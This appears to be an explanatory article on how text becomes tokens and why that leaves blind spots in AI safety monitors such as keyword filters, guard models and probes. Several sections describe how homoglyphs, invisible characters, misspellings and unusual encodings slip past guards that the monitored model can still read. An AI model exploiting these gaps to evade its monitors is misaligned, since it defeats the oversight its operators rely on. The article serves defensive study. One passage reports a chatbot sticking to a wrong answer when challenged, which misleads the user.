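# How input representation creates blind spots in AI safety monitoring

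## What does a model receive when it reads text?

Input representation is the form in which a program receives information. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work on numbers, so other software must first convert every message into numbers. This conversion loses some properties of the text, and a tiny change in spelling can greatly change what the model receives.

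Safety engineers need to understand how text is converted for a model, because the companies that run these models also run monitors, which check a model's inputs, outputs or internal workings for danger. A monitor may be a list of forbidden words, a second model or a person reading transcripts. Different monitors receive text at different stages of the conversion, so the same message can reach each of them in a different form. A monitor has a blind spot when it cannot detect a difference that matters for safety, or has never learned to interpret it.

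### From the screen to the model

A screen shows a row of shapes, called glyphs, for the sentence "The café is open." The font determines how the glyphs look, but changing the font does not change the stored text.

A computer stores text as a series of code points. A code point is the number that the Unicode Standard, the catalogue of characters used by nearly all modern software, assigns to a character, regardless of how the character looks on screen. The small Latin letter "a" is number 97. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter on the standard's design, provides for 1,114,112 code points. The Consortium's *Announcing the Unicode Standard, Version 18.0* (2026) puts the number of characters that have one at 172,808.

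The standard identifies characters and leaves their shapes to the fonts, so text that looks the same to a reader can be encoded differently. Letters from different scripts get different code points even when they look the same. For example, most fonts draw the Latin "a" and its Cyrillic counterpart identically, but software treats them as unrelated letters. Such pairs are called look-alike characters, or homoglyphs. A single visible letter can also have two encodings. The "é" in "café" may be one code point, or it may be a plain "e" followed by a separate code point for the accent, so our sentence has 17 or 18 code points depending on which encoding is used.

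Some code points are invisible. The Unicode Standard calls many of them format characters, and they have legitimate uses, such as marking where a paragraph ends or controlling how neighbouring letters join. Software reads them like any other characters. The Unicode Consortium has begun to treat some of them as a security issue. Its announcement of version 18.0 recommends that programs make improper uses of one family visible, because research has shown that attackers can use these characters to attack AI applications.

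Computers store and send code points as bytes, units with 256 possible values. The usual scheme, UTF-8, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, digit or common punctuation mark, two for the letters of many other alphabets, three for Hindi or Chinese characters and four for most emoji. "The café is open." takes 18 bytes when "é" is a single code point and 19 when it is two. This step loses no information, because software can always recover the exact code points from the bytes.

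A program called the tokenizer then cuts the text into tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, and each has a fixed number in the tokenizer's vocabulary. The model receives these numbers instead of the letters.

The model uses each token's number only to look up a row in a large table called the embedding matrix. That row is a vector, a list of numbers that training has adjusted to help predict text. If the vocabulary has V tokens and each vector has d entries, the table has V rows and d columns, and token number t enters the model as row t. The translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) used vectors with 620 entries. The table doesn't record how tokens are spelled, so a model has to learn anything it can do with spelling from the contexts in which tokens appear.

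The model receives only the vectors at the end of this chain, not the shapes a person sees on the screen. Of the steps in between, how the tokenizer splits text most affects which differences are easy for a model to detect. Some experimental models skip the tokenizer and read bytes, and vision models receive image patches, which are small squares of pixels, instead of tokens.

### How a tokenizer learns where to cut

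Early neural translation systems split text into whole words and had vocabularies of perhaps 30,000 to 50,000 words. Any word outside the vocabulary was treated as unknown, which is a problem in a language like German, where speakers freely form new compounds. Using single letters avoids this problem but makes every text several times longer, so it takes more time and computation to process. Subword tokenization is a compromise that keeps common words whole and splits rare strings into pieces.

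Sennrich and colleagues borrowed byte-pair encoding, a compression method that Philip Gage had published in 1994. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard and criticizes developers for adopting it and reusing old vocabularies without much thought.

Sennrich and colleagues illustrate the method with a toy example in their paper's sample program. The whole training text consists of "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A mark at the end of each word lets software restore the spaces afterwards and distinguishes the "est" at the end of "newest" from the "est" in the middle of "western".

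At the outset every word is a string of single letters plus the mark. The program counts each pair of neighbours. An "e" followed by an "s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". So does "s" with "t", and so does "t" with the end mark. The program settles the tie in favour of the pair it met first, and "es" becomes a new symbol. Then it counts again and merges again, until it has made as many merges as its designer asked for. The first five go like this:

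| Merge | Pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e, s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es, t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est, end | 9 | est+end |
| 4 | l, o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo, w | 7 | low |

The counts change as the merges proceed. The pair "we" starts with eight occurrences, just behind the most frequent pairs, but six of those are in "newest". After the first merge combines "e" and "s" into "es", the "w" in "newest" is followed by "es" instead of "e". The count for "we" falls to two, and the pair never becomes a token. Much of any real vocabulary depends on small accidents like this.

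The vocabulary starts with ten letters and the end mark, eleven symbols in all, and five merges bring it to sixteen. If we number the symbols from 0 in the order they were added, "est+end" is 13 and "low" is 15.

The word "lowest" was not in the tokenizer's training text. To encode it, the tokenizer splits the word into letters, adds the end mark and applies its merges in the order it learned them. It joins "e" and "s", then adds "t", then the end mark. Next it joins "l" and "o", then adds "w". This leaves two tokens, "low" and "est+end", which the model receives as the numbers 15 and 13.

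The program cut the word where a linguist would have, but only by luck, because it uses only counts. At this stage "newest", the most common word in the corpus, is still four tokens: "n", "e", "w" and "est+end". By the eighth of the program's ten merges, "newest" has become a single token with its own number. That number has no visible connection to the number for "est+end", which is still a separate token in "lowest" and "widest". Even this four-word example illustrates the complaint by Alqahtani and colleagues that token boundaries often follow statistical accidents when they should follow the structure of language.

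Still, splitting words into pieces helped systems translate rare words. Of 100 rare German words that Sennrich and colleagues examined, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, which a system can often translate or copy piece by piece. Their best subword system for English to German scored 41.8 on rare words, against 36.8 for a system that kept words whole and looked up those outside its vocabulary in a dictionary. (These are F1 scores, which combine the share of the right words that a system produced with the share of its words that were right; 100 is perfect.) On words that had never appeared in training, the dictionary system scored slightly higher, 36.8 to 33.6, so familiar pieces do not guarantee that a model can work out a new word's meaning.

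Real vocabularies are far larger. Hugging Face's *Tokenization algorithms*, the documentation of a widely used software library, lists 50,257 tokens for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. These are 256 byte values, 50,000 tokens formed by merges and one special token that marks the end of a text. Because the tokenizer starts from bytes instead of letters, it can split any text, down to single bytes if necessary.

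Two other methods are common. WordPiece, which Google's BERT models use, also merges pairs, but it scores each pair by dividing the pair's count by the product of its two parts' counts. In Hugging Face's example, "u" and "g" appear together 20 times and "g" and "s" only 5 times, yet WordPiece merges "gs" first because "s" is rare and nearly always follows "g". To split a new word, it takes the longest token that matches the beginning, then the longest that matches what is left. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) speeds up this process. Unigram, described in *Subword Regularization* (Kudo, 2018), starts with far too many candidate tokens, gives each a probability and repeatedly discards those whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text. It then splits a text in the way that gives the highest product of token probabilities. *Between words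 and characters* (2021), a history of the field, notes that SentencePiece, which is often listed with these methods, is a software package that offers both byte-pair encoding and Unigram. Because tokenization methods differ, two models that a monitoring system relies on can receive the same sentence split into different tokens.

### What each monitor reads

The simplest monitor is a keyword filter, which compares stretches of text with a list. It works on code points or bytes, before any tokenizer runs, and it looks for exact matches. Even "A" and "a" don't match, because Unicode gives them separate codes. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that this choice makes text easier to display but harder to compare. Filters therefore often convert everything to lower case before they look for a match. This is a simple case of normalization, the rewriting of text into a standard form before a model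 or filter reads it.

A guard model is a model trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Qwen3Guard, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, is a well-documented example. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions, each in three sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The generative version receives a written safety policy along with the conversation and labels the content as safe, unsafe, or "controversial" for cases on which reasonable policies differ. It was trained on about 1.19 million labelled samples. But Qwen3Guard is itself a language model, so its input goes through the same chain from code points to vectors. It checks tokens, and how it classifies them depends on its training.

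The streaming version classifies each token as the monitored model produces it. It multiplies the vector that the guard's last layer has computed for the token by a learned matrix, rescales the result, multiplies it by a second matrix and converts the outcome into probabilities for the three labels. It raises an alarm only after two suspicious tokens in a row. In nearly 86% of 813 test replies, the first token that the guard flagged fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked. When the text also included a model's informal reasoning before its answer, the guard detected the problem within the first 128 tokens only about two thirds of the time.

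Developers can also ask a general model to act as a judge, using only written instructions. It too reads tokens, produced by its own tokenizer. Zhao and colleagues used a much larger Qwen model this way and compared it with WildGuard, an older guard model. Both graded the same small model's answers to the same prompts. The Qwen judge rated 47.5% of the answers safe, and WildGuard rated 64.7% safe. The gap probably has more to do with what each monitor counts as harmful than with how it receives the text. A monitor can miss things for reasons unrelated to tokens, so any study of blind spots has to rule those reasons out.

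A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes on the way to its answer, rather than text. The streaming Qwen3Guard resembles a probe, but its classifiers read the guard's own activations, whereas a probe normally reads those of the model being monitored. A probe therefore depends on that model's tokenizer and on whatever the model's layers have preserved. If the model's computation has dropped a distinction, the probe cannot recover it.

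A model receives tokens, while human reviewers see the shapes of characters unless their software displays code points. The Qwen team encountered this difference when it tried to measure how quickly its streaming guard reacts. Ideally, annotators would have marked the token at which each reply became unsafe, but annotators tend to disagree about the exact token, so the team had them mark the sentence instead.

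### Two ways to miss a difference

There are two kinds of blind spot, and they need different fixes. In a *lost difference*, two different inputs become identical before they reach the observer. In an *unlearned difference*, the inputs stay distinct, but at least one arrives in a form that the observer never learned to interpret.

The toy tokenizer can erase the difference between words. Its vocabulary has no "b", "c" or "h". Tokenizers that start from characters commonly replace any missing character with a single "unknown" symbol. If this one does so, "bow", "cow" and "how" all become the unknown symbol, "o", "w" and the end mark, and a model would receive the same four numbers for all three words.

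More training will not help such a model. Let r(x) be the form in which a text x reaches an observer, and let g be any rule the observer applies to it. If r(x) = r(y), then g(r(x)) = g(r(y)) for every possible g. Training changes g, but the difference between the two texts was already lost in r. The observer may still guess from context that the word was probably "cow", but it can never check. The only fix is to change what the observer receives, as GPT-2's tokenizer did when it started from bytes and made the unknown symbol unnecessary.

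Other observers, such as filters and human reviewers, routinely miss differences between texts. A filter that converts text to lower case cannot distinguish "Polish" from "polish". A human reviewer cannot distinguish the two encodings of "café" or tell whether a line contains invisible characters. This is normal for people and mostly harmless.

Mistyping "lowest" from the earlier example as "lowesst" produces an unlearned difference. A human reader hardly slows down, but the toy tokenizer, with its five merges, can no longer build "est+end". It produces "low", "es", "s", "t" and the end mark, so the model receives 15, 11, 7, 8, 3 instead of 15, 13. This splitting of a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens after a small change in spelling is called fragmentation. Anyone with the vocabulary list could still recover the spelling from the five numbers. The model, however, doesn't use that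 list. It relies on what it learned about those tokens in training, where they may never have appeared in this order.

Even text with identical spelling can reach a model as different inputs. Kudo shows five ways to cut "Hello World" with a single vocabulary. One gives the numbers 13586, 137, 255 and another gives 320, 7363, 255, so only the last number is the same. He writes that a translation model handles them "as completely different inputs". Ordinarily, a tokenizer always cuts the same text the same way, so these differences do not occur.

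Guard models can also fail on text they receive intact because they haven't learned enough about it. On a multilingual set of prompts in the Qwen team's report, WildGuard had an F1 score of 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic, while the largest Qwen3Guard, in its stricter setting, scored 92.1 and 88.4. F1 here combines the share of harmful prompts that a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are justified. Arabic made up nearly 5% of Qwen3Guard's training samples. The two guards differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training data, but the most likely explanation is that Arabic text reached both of them intact and only one had learned enough about it. Attackers can exploit the same weakness deliberately. *Broken-Token* (2025) reports that guardrails often fail to recognize a threat in unusually encoded text that the model behind them can still interpret.

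Diagnosing a blind spot starts with the observer's actual input. If two texts arrive as identical numbers, or as identical pixels on a reviewer's screen, the difference is lost, and comparing the inputs is enough to show this without running a model. If the inputs differ, the observer may have failed to extract the difference, or it may have extracted it and applied the wrong policy. Training on suitable examples can help with the first problem, as can normalization, which turns unusual forms into familiar ones. But normalization works by making different inputs identical, so each rule also removes a distinction from the input, and someone has to decide which distinctions the observer can do without.

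A blind spot is specific to an observer, and one character can cause several. Suppose a café owner with a Russian keyboard types the "a" in "café" as the Cyrillic look-alike. A human reviewer can't see the difference. A keyword filter that searches for "café" receives the Cyrillic code point but has no rule linking it to the Latin letter, so it finds no match. A guard model receives an unusual sequence of tokens, which it may or may not have learned to interpret. The reviewer can't tell why the filter found nothing by reading the text on the screen, because the word still looks like "café".

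## Can a model tell which letters its tokens contain?

The embedding matrix doesn't record how tokens are spelled, but most chatbots can spell "language" when asked. They must have learned the letters from their training text. How much a model learns this way matters for monitoring because, when a misspelling splits a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, the letters in those tokens are one of the few clues that connect them with the word.

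### How spelling gets into the vectors

Predicting text is easier for a model that has learned some spelling. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-2, whose tokenizer keeps "dictionary" whole but cuts "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries". The two words share no token, though they mean nearly the same thing. A model that has learned which letters the tokens contain can apply what it knows about one word to the other. It has to learn many spellings more than once, because a capital letter or a leading space changes the token. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) reports finding "apple" 11 times in GPT-4's vocabulary.

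In *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, Sato and Sasano (2026) trained small language models on about 13 billion tokens of web text to find out where this knowledge comes from. A classifier then predicted from a single token's vector whether the token contained a given letter. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 66.7% on vectors from the small models and 84.0% on vectors from GPT-J, a much larger public model.

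Next they corrupted the training text to see which clues mattered. In one version they replaced each vocabulary entry with a fixed random string. Sentences kept their grammar, but "dreams" and "dreaming" no longer looked alike, and the score fell to 53.8%. In another version they replaced every letter with a new random one each time it appeared, keeping only the spaces. The score was 58.2%, though they had expected 50%.

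The remaining clue came from the tokenizer. In the toy tokenizer described earlier, for instance, "w" never follows "lo", because the program would have merged the two into "low". A model can learn something about the letters in neighboring tokens from such missing combinations. When Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer with simple, known merge rules and ran it on the noise, the classifier scored 62.4%. Scrambling the resulting tokens erased the pattern, and the score fell to 50.1%.

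The classifier was more accurate on short tokens than on long ones. On the ordinary web text, it was right 80.4% of the time for tokens of up to three letters and 62.3% of the time for tokens of seven or more. The vectors of long tokens, which compress text best, are therefore the least reliable record of their letters.

### Spelling a token out

Spelling a token requires more than knowing that it contains an "e". Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, gave four models of about 7 billion parameters three worked examples and then asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right. Meta's LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.41% correctly and Amber-6.7B only 58.86%. Each model had to spell tokens from its own vocabulary, 19,724 for LLaMA3 and 6,130 for Amber, so part of the gap may come from differences between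 the two sets of tokens.

All four models got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later letter but stayed above 70% through the fifth. Hiraoka and Inui looked for the cause by training classifiers on the models' vectors. In the three models with large vocabularies, classifiers could identify a token's first letter from its embedding, the vector that enters the model, more than 80% of the time, but they were less accurate for each later letter. Classifiers trained on vectors from the last layers recovered nearly every letter. In LLaMA3-8B, accuracy rose sharply a little under halfway through the network. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the model's layers have to reconstruct most of a token's spelling.

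More recent work has found more letter information in the embedding. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) examined 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one set of classifiers on a word's tokens in a sentence with no question about the word ("The word 'cat' appears in this sentence."), and another on the end of a prompt with such a question, for example about its last letter. In every model, the classifiers trained on the word's own tokens predicted its first, last and most frequent letters better than simple guesses from other properties of the word. About 70% of that signal was already in the embedding.

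The question added a second signal in the later layers, which grew with model size. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, classifiers recovered the last letter less well from the place where the answer forms than from the word itself, but in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 they recovered it better from the place where the answer forms. Perhaps the embedding holds a rough record of a token's letters and the later layers work out which letter is needed to answer the question, but Acharya and colleagues leave open what those layers do.

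Guard models tend to be small because they have to check everything another model reads or writes. The smallest Qwen3Guard is the same size as Qwen3-0.6B, and its task doesn't prompt it to work out spellings. It probably has to rely on whatever spelling information its embeddings contain, although none of these studies tested a guard model.

### Do tokens explain miscounted letters?

For a long time, chatbots answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. The popular explanation is that they receive tokens and so have no access to the letters. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026), a benchmark that first appeared in August 2025, tests that explanation at scale. It uses 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters, drawn from ordinary text, and asks seven models four kinds of question. The models all date from 2024 or earlier and had to reply with only a number. The questions count positions from 0.

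| Task | Example | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | "s" in "mississippi": 4 | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count different letters | "balloon": 5 | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Find a letter's first position | "e" in "cheese": 2 | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Find a letter's last position | "n" in "cinnamon": 7 | 32.4% | 63.1% |

So the strawberry question belongs to the easiest of the four tasks. Uzan and Pinter then calculated how accuracy correlated with various properties of the word. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which accuracy falls as the property increases.) For counting one letter, the correlation with the number of tokens in the word averaged only −0.05. The correlation was stronger for word length, at −0.21, and strongest for the number of times the letter occurred, at −0.31. If tokenization alone caused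 miscounting, the number of tokens should have correlated more strongly with accuracy.

On the two tasks that required finding a letter's position, however, GPT-4o, the best of the seven models, was less accurate when the letter was in a longer token. Token length was the strongest predictor of its accuracy, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. A likely reason is that a token's vector can record that the token contains an "n" without recording where the "n" is. The correlations are modest, since −0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in whether GPT-4o was right. On average across all seven models, a letter's first position in the word predicted errors better than token length did.

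Two models rarely failed on the same questions when counting a letter, but most models other than GPT-4o did when finding a letter's last position. All seven use byte-pair encoding, so a second model of the same kind would be a poor check on the first for tasks that depend on letter positions.

A newer benchmark gives better evidence that tokens are the problem. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length. Random strings contain few familiar chunks, so tokenizers cut them into smaller pieces, about 1.9 characters per token against 3.2 for English. Out of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. They should have been harder if unfamiliar text were the problem. Smaller tokens seem to help on some tasks, but most of the comparisons showed no clear difference.

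Larni and colleagues also asked models how many characters a word has. Without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words that form a single token to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. They attribute the fall to tokenization, but words with more tokens are usually longer, and the characters in longer words are harder to count anyway.

There is also evidence that models fail to use letter information they have already extracted. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to count a letter that occurred one, two or three times. Most did little better than guessing, and the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1. Yet classifiers that read the models' activations at the end of the word recovered the right number more than 80% of the time in most layers, including when the model's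 answer was wrong. The last layers seemed to suppress the correct answer in favour of a stock reply.

That 80% may be an overestimate. Long words tend to contain more repeated letters, so a classifier can predict letter counts fairly well from clues such as length. Acharya and colleagues found that their count classifiers did no better than such shortcuts until the researchers chose words for which the shortcuts were useless. The evidence that the last layers suppress the right answer does not depend on the classifiers, but it comes from small models that had to answer immediately.

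### Giving a model its letters

A more direct test of the popular explanation is to give a model a word as separate letters and see whether it stops miscounting them. This works because the same text can be split into tokens from one vocabulary in several ways, as Kudo's "Hello World" example showed. A word of n letters has up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ divisions, depending on which pieces are in the vocabulary. For "cat" there are up to four: the whole word, "c" and "at", "ca" and "t", or three single letters. Any division other than the tokenizer's usual one is called a non-standard tokenization. A researcher who controls the model's input can choose one, but ordinary users cannot.

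Zheng and colleagues fed Llama-3.1-8B words one letter per token and asked how often the most common letter occurred. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. Tokenization therefore caused some of the errors, but the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. The test may understate the effect of tokenization, because the model was rarely trained on words in this form, and one that had always read single letters might count them better.

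Models can read text surprisingly well when it is cut at random or into single characters. Zheng and colleagues tested three models of about the same size on 20 benchmarks, from general knowledge to school mathematics, with the questions cut in these ways. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random cuts and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. OLMo's loss was about four times Qwen's in both cases. If a guard handles such text badly and the model it watches handles it well, the guard will miss things that the model can act on.

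The models tested had all gone through instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Versions without it produced gibberish when their input was split into single characters, though they could still recognize the words. Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a word split in an unusual way about nine times in ten, with or without instruction tuning. But when given a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split in an unusual way, it picked out the misspelled one only about half the time.

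Sometimes a tokenizer's standard way of splitting text is a bad one. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a number in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do with commas, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Rabe and colleagues kept the standard tokens and put the spelling into the vectors instead. Their "spelling bee embeddings", published in January 2026, add 256 new vectors to a model, one for each possible byte. For a token t, the model receives

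v(t) = ½ [ e(t) + (1/α) (R₁b₁ + R₂b₂ + … + R₁₆b₁₆) ]

Here e(t) is the token's ordinary embedding and b₁ to b₁₆ are the vectors for its first 16 bytes. Each Rᵢ rotates a byte's vector by an amount that depends on its position, so that "tac" and "cat" are represented differently. The constant α keeps the spelling part about as large as the ordinary embedding. The text does not get longer, and the extra computation is negligible.

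Researchers trained two models of about 800 million parameters on the same text, one with the new embeddings and one without. Both answered short spelling questions after seeing three examples. The new embeddings raised accuracy from 12.6% to 27.4% on counting a letter and from 10.3% to 16.2% on naming the letter at a given position. Neither model reversed any of 100 words correctly, and both usually wrote the word forwards.

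These models were very small by current standards, so their low scores don't show what a large model could do. Direct access to the spelling more than doubled the counting score, but almost three in four answers were still wrong, so having the letters is a separate ability from using them.

The new embeddings also made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary text, an improvement that Rabe and colleagues equate with about 8% less computation. Most of this improvement must come from something other than correct spelling, because about three quarters of it remained when the team gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random. The improvement therefore does not show that ordinary models suffer generally from not knowing how words are spelled.

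### Tokens that training barely touched

All of this assumes that each token appeared often enough in training for the model to learn about it. Developers fix the vocabulary before they train the model, sometimes using different text, so a string that was common enough to become a token may be rare in the training data. The token still has a row in the embedding matrix, but training rarely adjusts that row, so it stays close to its random starting values. Tokens that make a model behave strangely, usually for this reason, are called glitch tokens.

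OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-003 had a single token for "TheNitrome". When researchers asked what it knew about TheNitrome, it began to describe curry. When they added a space after "The", the tokenizer split the name differently, and the model correctly replied that Nitrome is a game developer. The model had the information but could not access it from the single token. Other failures are easier to overlook. When asked to repeat the German word "wurden", Llama-2-13b-chat wrote "werden", a different form of the same verb.

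Glitch tokens are an extreme case of unlearned difference, because their vectors carry almost no meaning. Each vocabulary has its own glitch tokens, so a string that one model cannot interpret may be ordinary to another, and neither a keyword filter nor a human reviewer will flag it as odd.

### What reasoning and programs change

Models tested on CharBench had to answer with only a number. A model allowed to write before answering can spell the word out, which puts each letter in its own token, and then count the letters. It can also write a short program to count them. Uzan and Pinter note that both approaches reduce errors.

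Step-by-step reasoning helps unevenly. In SyntaxBench, it raised accuracy at measuring the length of English words with six or more tokens from 46.2% to 75%. Google's Gemma4-31B did about equally well with and without it on the four easier tasks. Reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-27B's score at recognizing palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt included four worked examples, but raised it from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had none.

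Some tasks were too hard for nearly every model either way. When Larni and colleagues gave models a document of 200 to 500 words and asked for the text between two character positions, the best score with four examples was 6.75%. They recommend using a program for such tasks. A program works on the stored characters, so tokens do not affect its count. But the model still has to call one and copy the text into it correctly. If the model copies "wurden" as "werden", the program will give an accurate answer for the wrong word.

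SyntaxBench includes no closed commercial systems and no models with more than 32 billion parameters. The evidence for the strongest models is anecdotal. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading chatbots could count the r's in "strawberry", but that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini still made mistakes on small variations, such as a spelling with an extra "r". The examples were picked by hand, so they don't show how often such errors occur, and newer models have since replaced all three.

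A product can fail even when a better model is available. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes an incident from September 2026 in which a user asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's are in "seventeen". It spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but answered three and stuck to that answer when the user objected. An OpenAI employee explained that the voice mode ran on an older model, which can pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. The model had just spelled out all four e's itself, so hidden letters are a poor explanation for the wrong count.

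Monitors have fewer chances to correct themselves in this way. The streaming Qwen3Guard writes nothing between tokens, so it cannot spell out a suspicious word or call a program to inspect it. In that respect, its conditions are closer to CharBench's than to those of a chatbot that reasons before it answers. Developers who want a monitor to account for exact spelling may have to run a character check before the text reaches the model.

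## Why can one changed letter disturb a model more than a missing word?

For a model that receives tokens, a typo can be a bigger change than a missing word. One changed letter can split the whole word into fragments, whereas deleting a word usually leaves the tokens around it unchanged. Human readers usually understand a sentence despite a typo, but they can miss its point if a word is missing. They can understand "The café is opwn", but they can't tell from "The café is" whether it is open.

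### Counting the tokens that change

The toy tokenizer encodes "lowest" as "low" and "est+end", which are tokens 15 and 13. It splits the misspelling "lowist" into "low", "i", "s", "t" and the end mark, much as it split "lowesst", so the model receives 15, 9, 7, 8, 3.

Getting from the old sequence to the new one takes four edits: replace 13 with 9, then insert 7, 8 and 3. Deleting the whole word takes only two, one for each token. This count is the token-edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one token sequence into another. Dividing it by the length of the original makes long and short texts comparable:

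d(x, y) = L(T(x), T(y)) / |T(x)|

Here T(x) and T(y) are the token sequences for the original text x and the altered text y, L is the number of edits between them, and |T(x)| is the number of tokens in the original. For "lowest" on its own, the misspelling scores 4/2 = 2 and the deletion 2/2 = 1.

Some typos are less disruptive. The toy tokenizer still splits "newest" into four tokens, so misspelling it as "nowest" replaces one token, while deleting the word removes all four. Relative to deletion, typos therefore change the most tokens in words that the tokenizer keeps in large pieces, which are mostly common words.

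Real tokenizers behave in the same way. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, list how several of them cut "doctor" and the typo "doctro". Leaving spaces aside, the edits come to:

| Tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" | Edits for the typo | Edits to delete the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro | 2 | 1 |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro | 2 | 1 |
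| Comma | do, ctor | doc, tro | 2 | 2 |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o | 2 | 6 |

ByT5 is a byte-level model, which means it reads raw bytes and has no larger pieces of text for a typo to split. The typo therefore changes much less of its input than the deletion does.

### How 27 models respond to damaged text

In a larger test, reported in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Amazon researchers Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) damaged ordinary English text at random and measured how much the output of 27 models changed. Nine were sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector so software can compare meanings. The other 18 were language models from nine families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

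The team damaged text in two main ways: character noise, which replaces each character with a random one with probability ε, and word dropout, which removes each word with the same probability. It raised ε in steps from 0 to 0.5. It also tested neighbouring-key typos and scanning errors, such as reading "rn" as "m". For the embedding models, it measured how well similarity scores for sentence pairs still agreed with people's ratings. For the language models, it measured how much the predicted probabilities for the next token changed, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69.

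The embedding models kept 87% to 89% of their score with a tenth of the words missing, but only 51% to 63% with a tenth of the characters wrong. In a subset of the language models, predictions shifted by an average of 0.17 for missing words and 0.30 for wrong characters.

The gap was wider when measured in tokens. Across five tokenizers, a 10% rate of character noise caused 0.66 to 0.86 edits per original token, 6 to 10 times as many as the 0.09 to 0.11 caused by word dropout. The ratio fell towards 4 at higher rates.

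The same error rate produces more mistakes when it applies to characters than when it applies to whole words. If each character has a 10% chance of being wrong, about 41% of five-letter words contain at least one error, whereas 10% word dropout affects only 10% of them. The gap is much smaller per mistake, with one wrong character changing 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one missing word changing 1.0 to 1.7.

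By a rough calculation, one wrong letter lowers an embedding model's score about as much as one missing word. The embedding models' scores fell approximately as e^(−kε), with k between 1.41 and 1.57 for missing words and between 5.68 and 8.70 for wrong characters. If words average five letters, the same ε produces about five times as many wrong letters as missing words. Dividing the character figures by five gives 1.1 to 1.7, so a wrong letter does slightly less damage than a missing word in the sturdiest models and slightly more in the most fragile.

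Tao and colleagues focused more on whether noise affects different models equally. They scaled each model's scores to its score on undamaged text, divided the standard deviation across models by the mean at each noise level, and averaged the results over the levels. For missing words, this spread was 2.2% among the embedding models and 2.0% among the language models. For wrong characters, it was 14.2% and 4.8%.

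The difference matters for anyone who tests monitors. A company that knows how one model copes with missing words can predict fairly well how another will, but it cannot transfer results on misspellings so easily from a chatbot to a guard model with a different tokenizer. The risk looks smaller for language models than for embedding models. The identity of the model explained 60% of the variation in how embedding models responded to wrong characters, but only 4.6% for the language models. (The two figures use different measures of response, so only the broad contrast counts.)

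### Is the tokenizer responsible?

As expected, models that share a tokenizer responded more alike to misspellings. The spread under character noise was 14.2% across all nine embedding models, but 8.6% among those that use BERT's tokenizer and 5.6% among those that use MiniLM's. This comparison is suggestive at best, because models with the same tokenizer often have related designs too.

In a second experiment with the same nine models, Tao and colleagues corrupted a fixed share of characters but grouped the errors into increasingly long blocks. Twelve scattered errors can damage twelve words, while twelve in a row may damage only two or three. As the blocks grew from one character to twelve, token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

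The team also trained four text-reading models with the same recipe. Three used subword tokens, and the fourth, CANINE, read single characters. With a tenth of the characters wrong, CANINE kept 70% of its score and the others kept 49% to 55%. All four kept 85% to 90% when words were missing. CANINE's 30% loss shows that wrong letters do harm even when a model doesn't use subword tokens.

Training also matters. Tao and colleagues took eight models that different developers had trained in six different ways, and gave them the same further training on pairs of sentences with related meanings. The spread between the models under word dropout fell from 14.3% to 2.8%. Under character noise, it fell from 29.7% to 13.0% and stayed there. The shared training made the models respond similarly to missing words, but only partly offset differences in how their tokenizers split misspelled ones.

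### What token-edit distance leaves out

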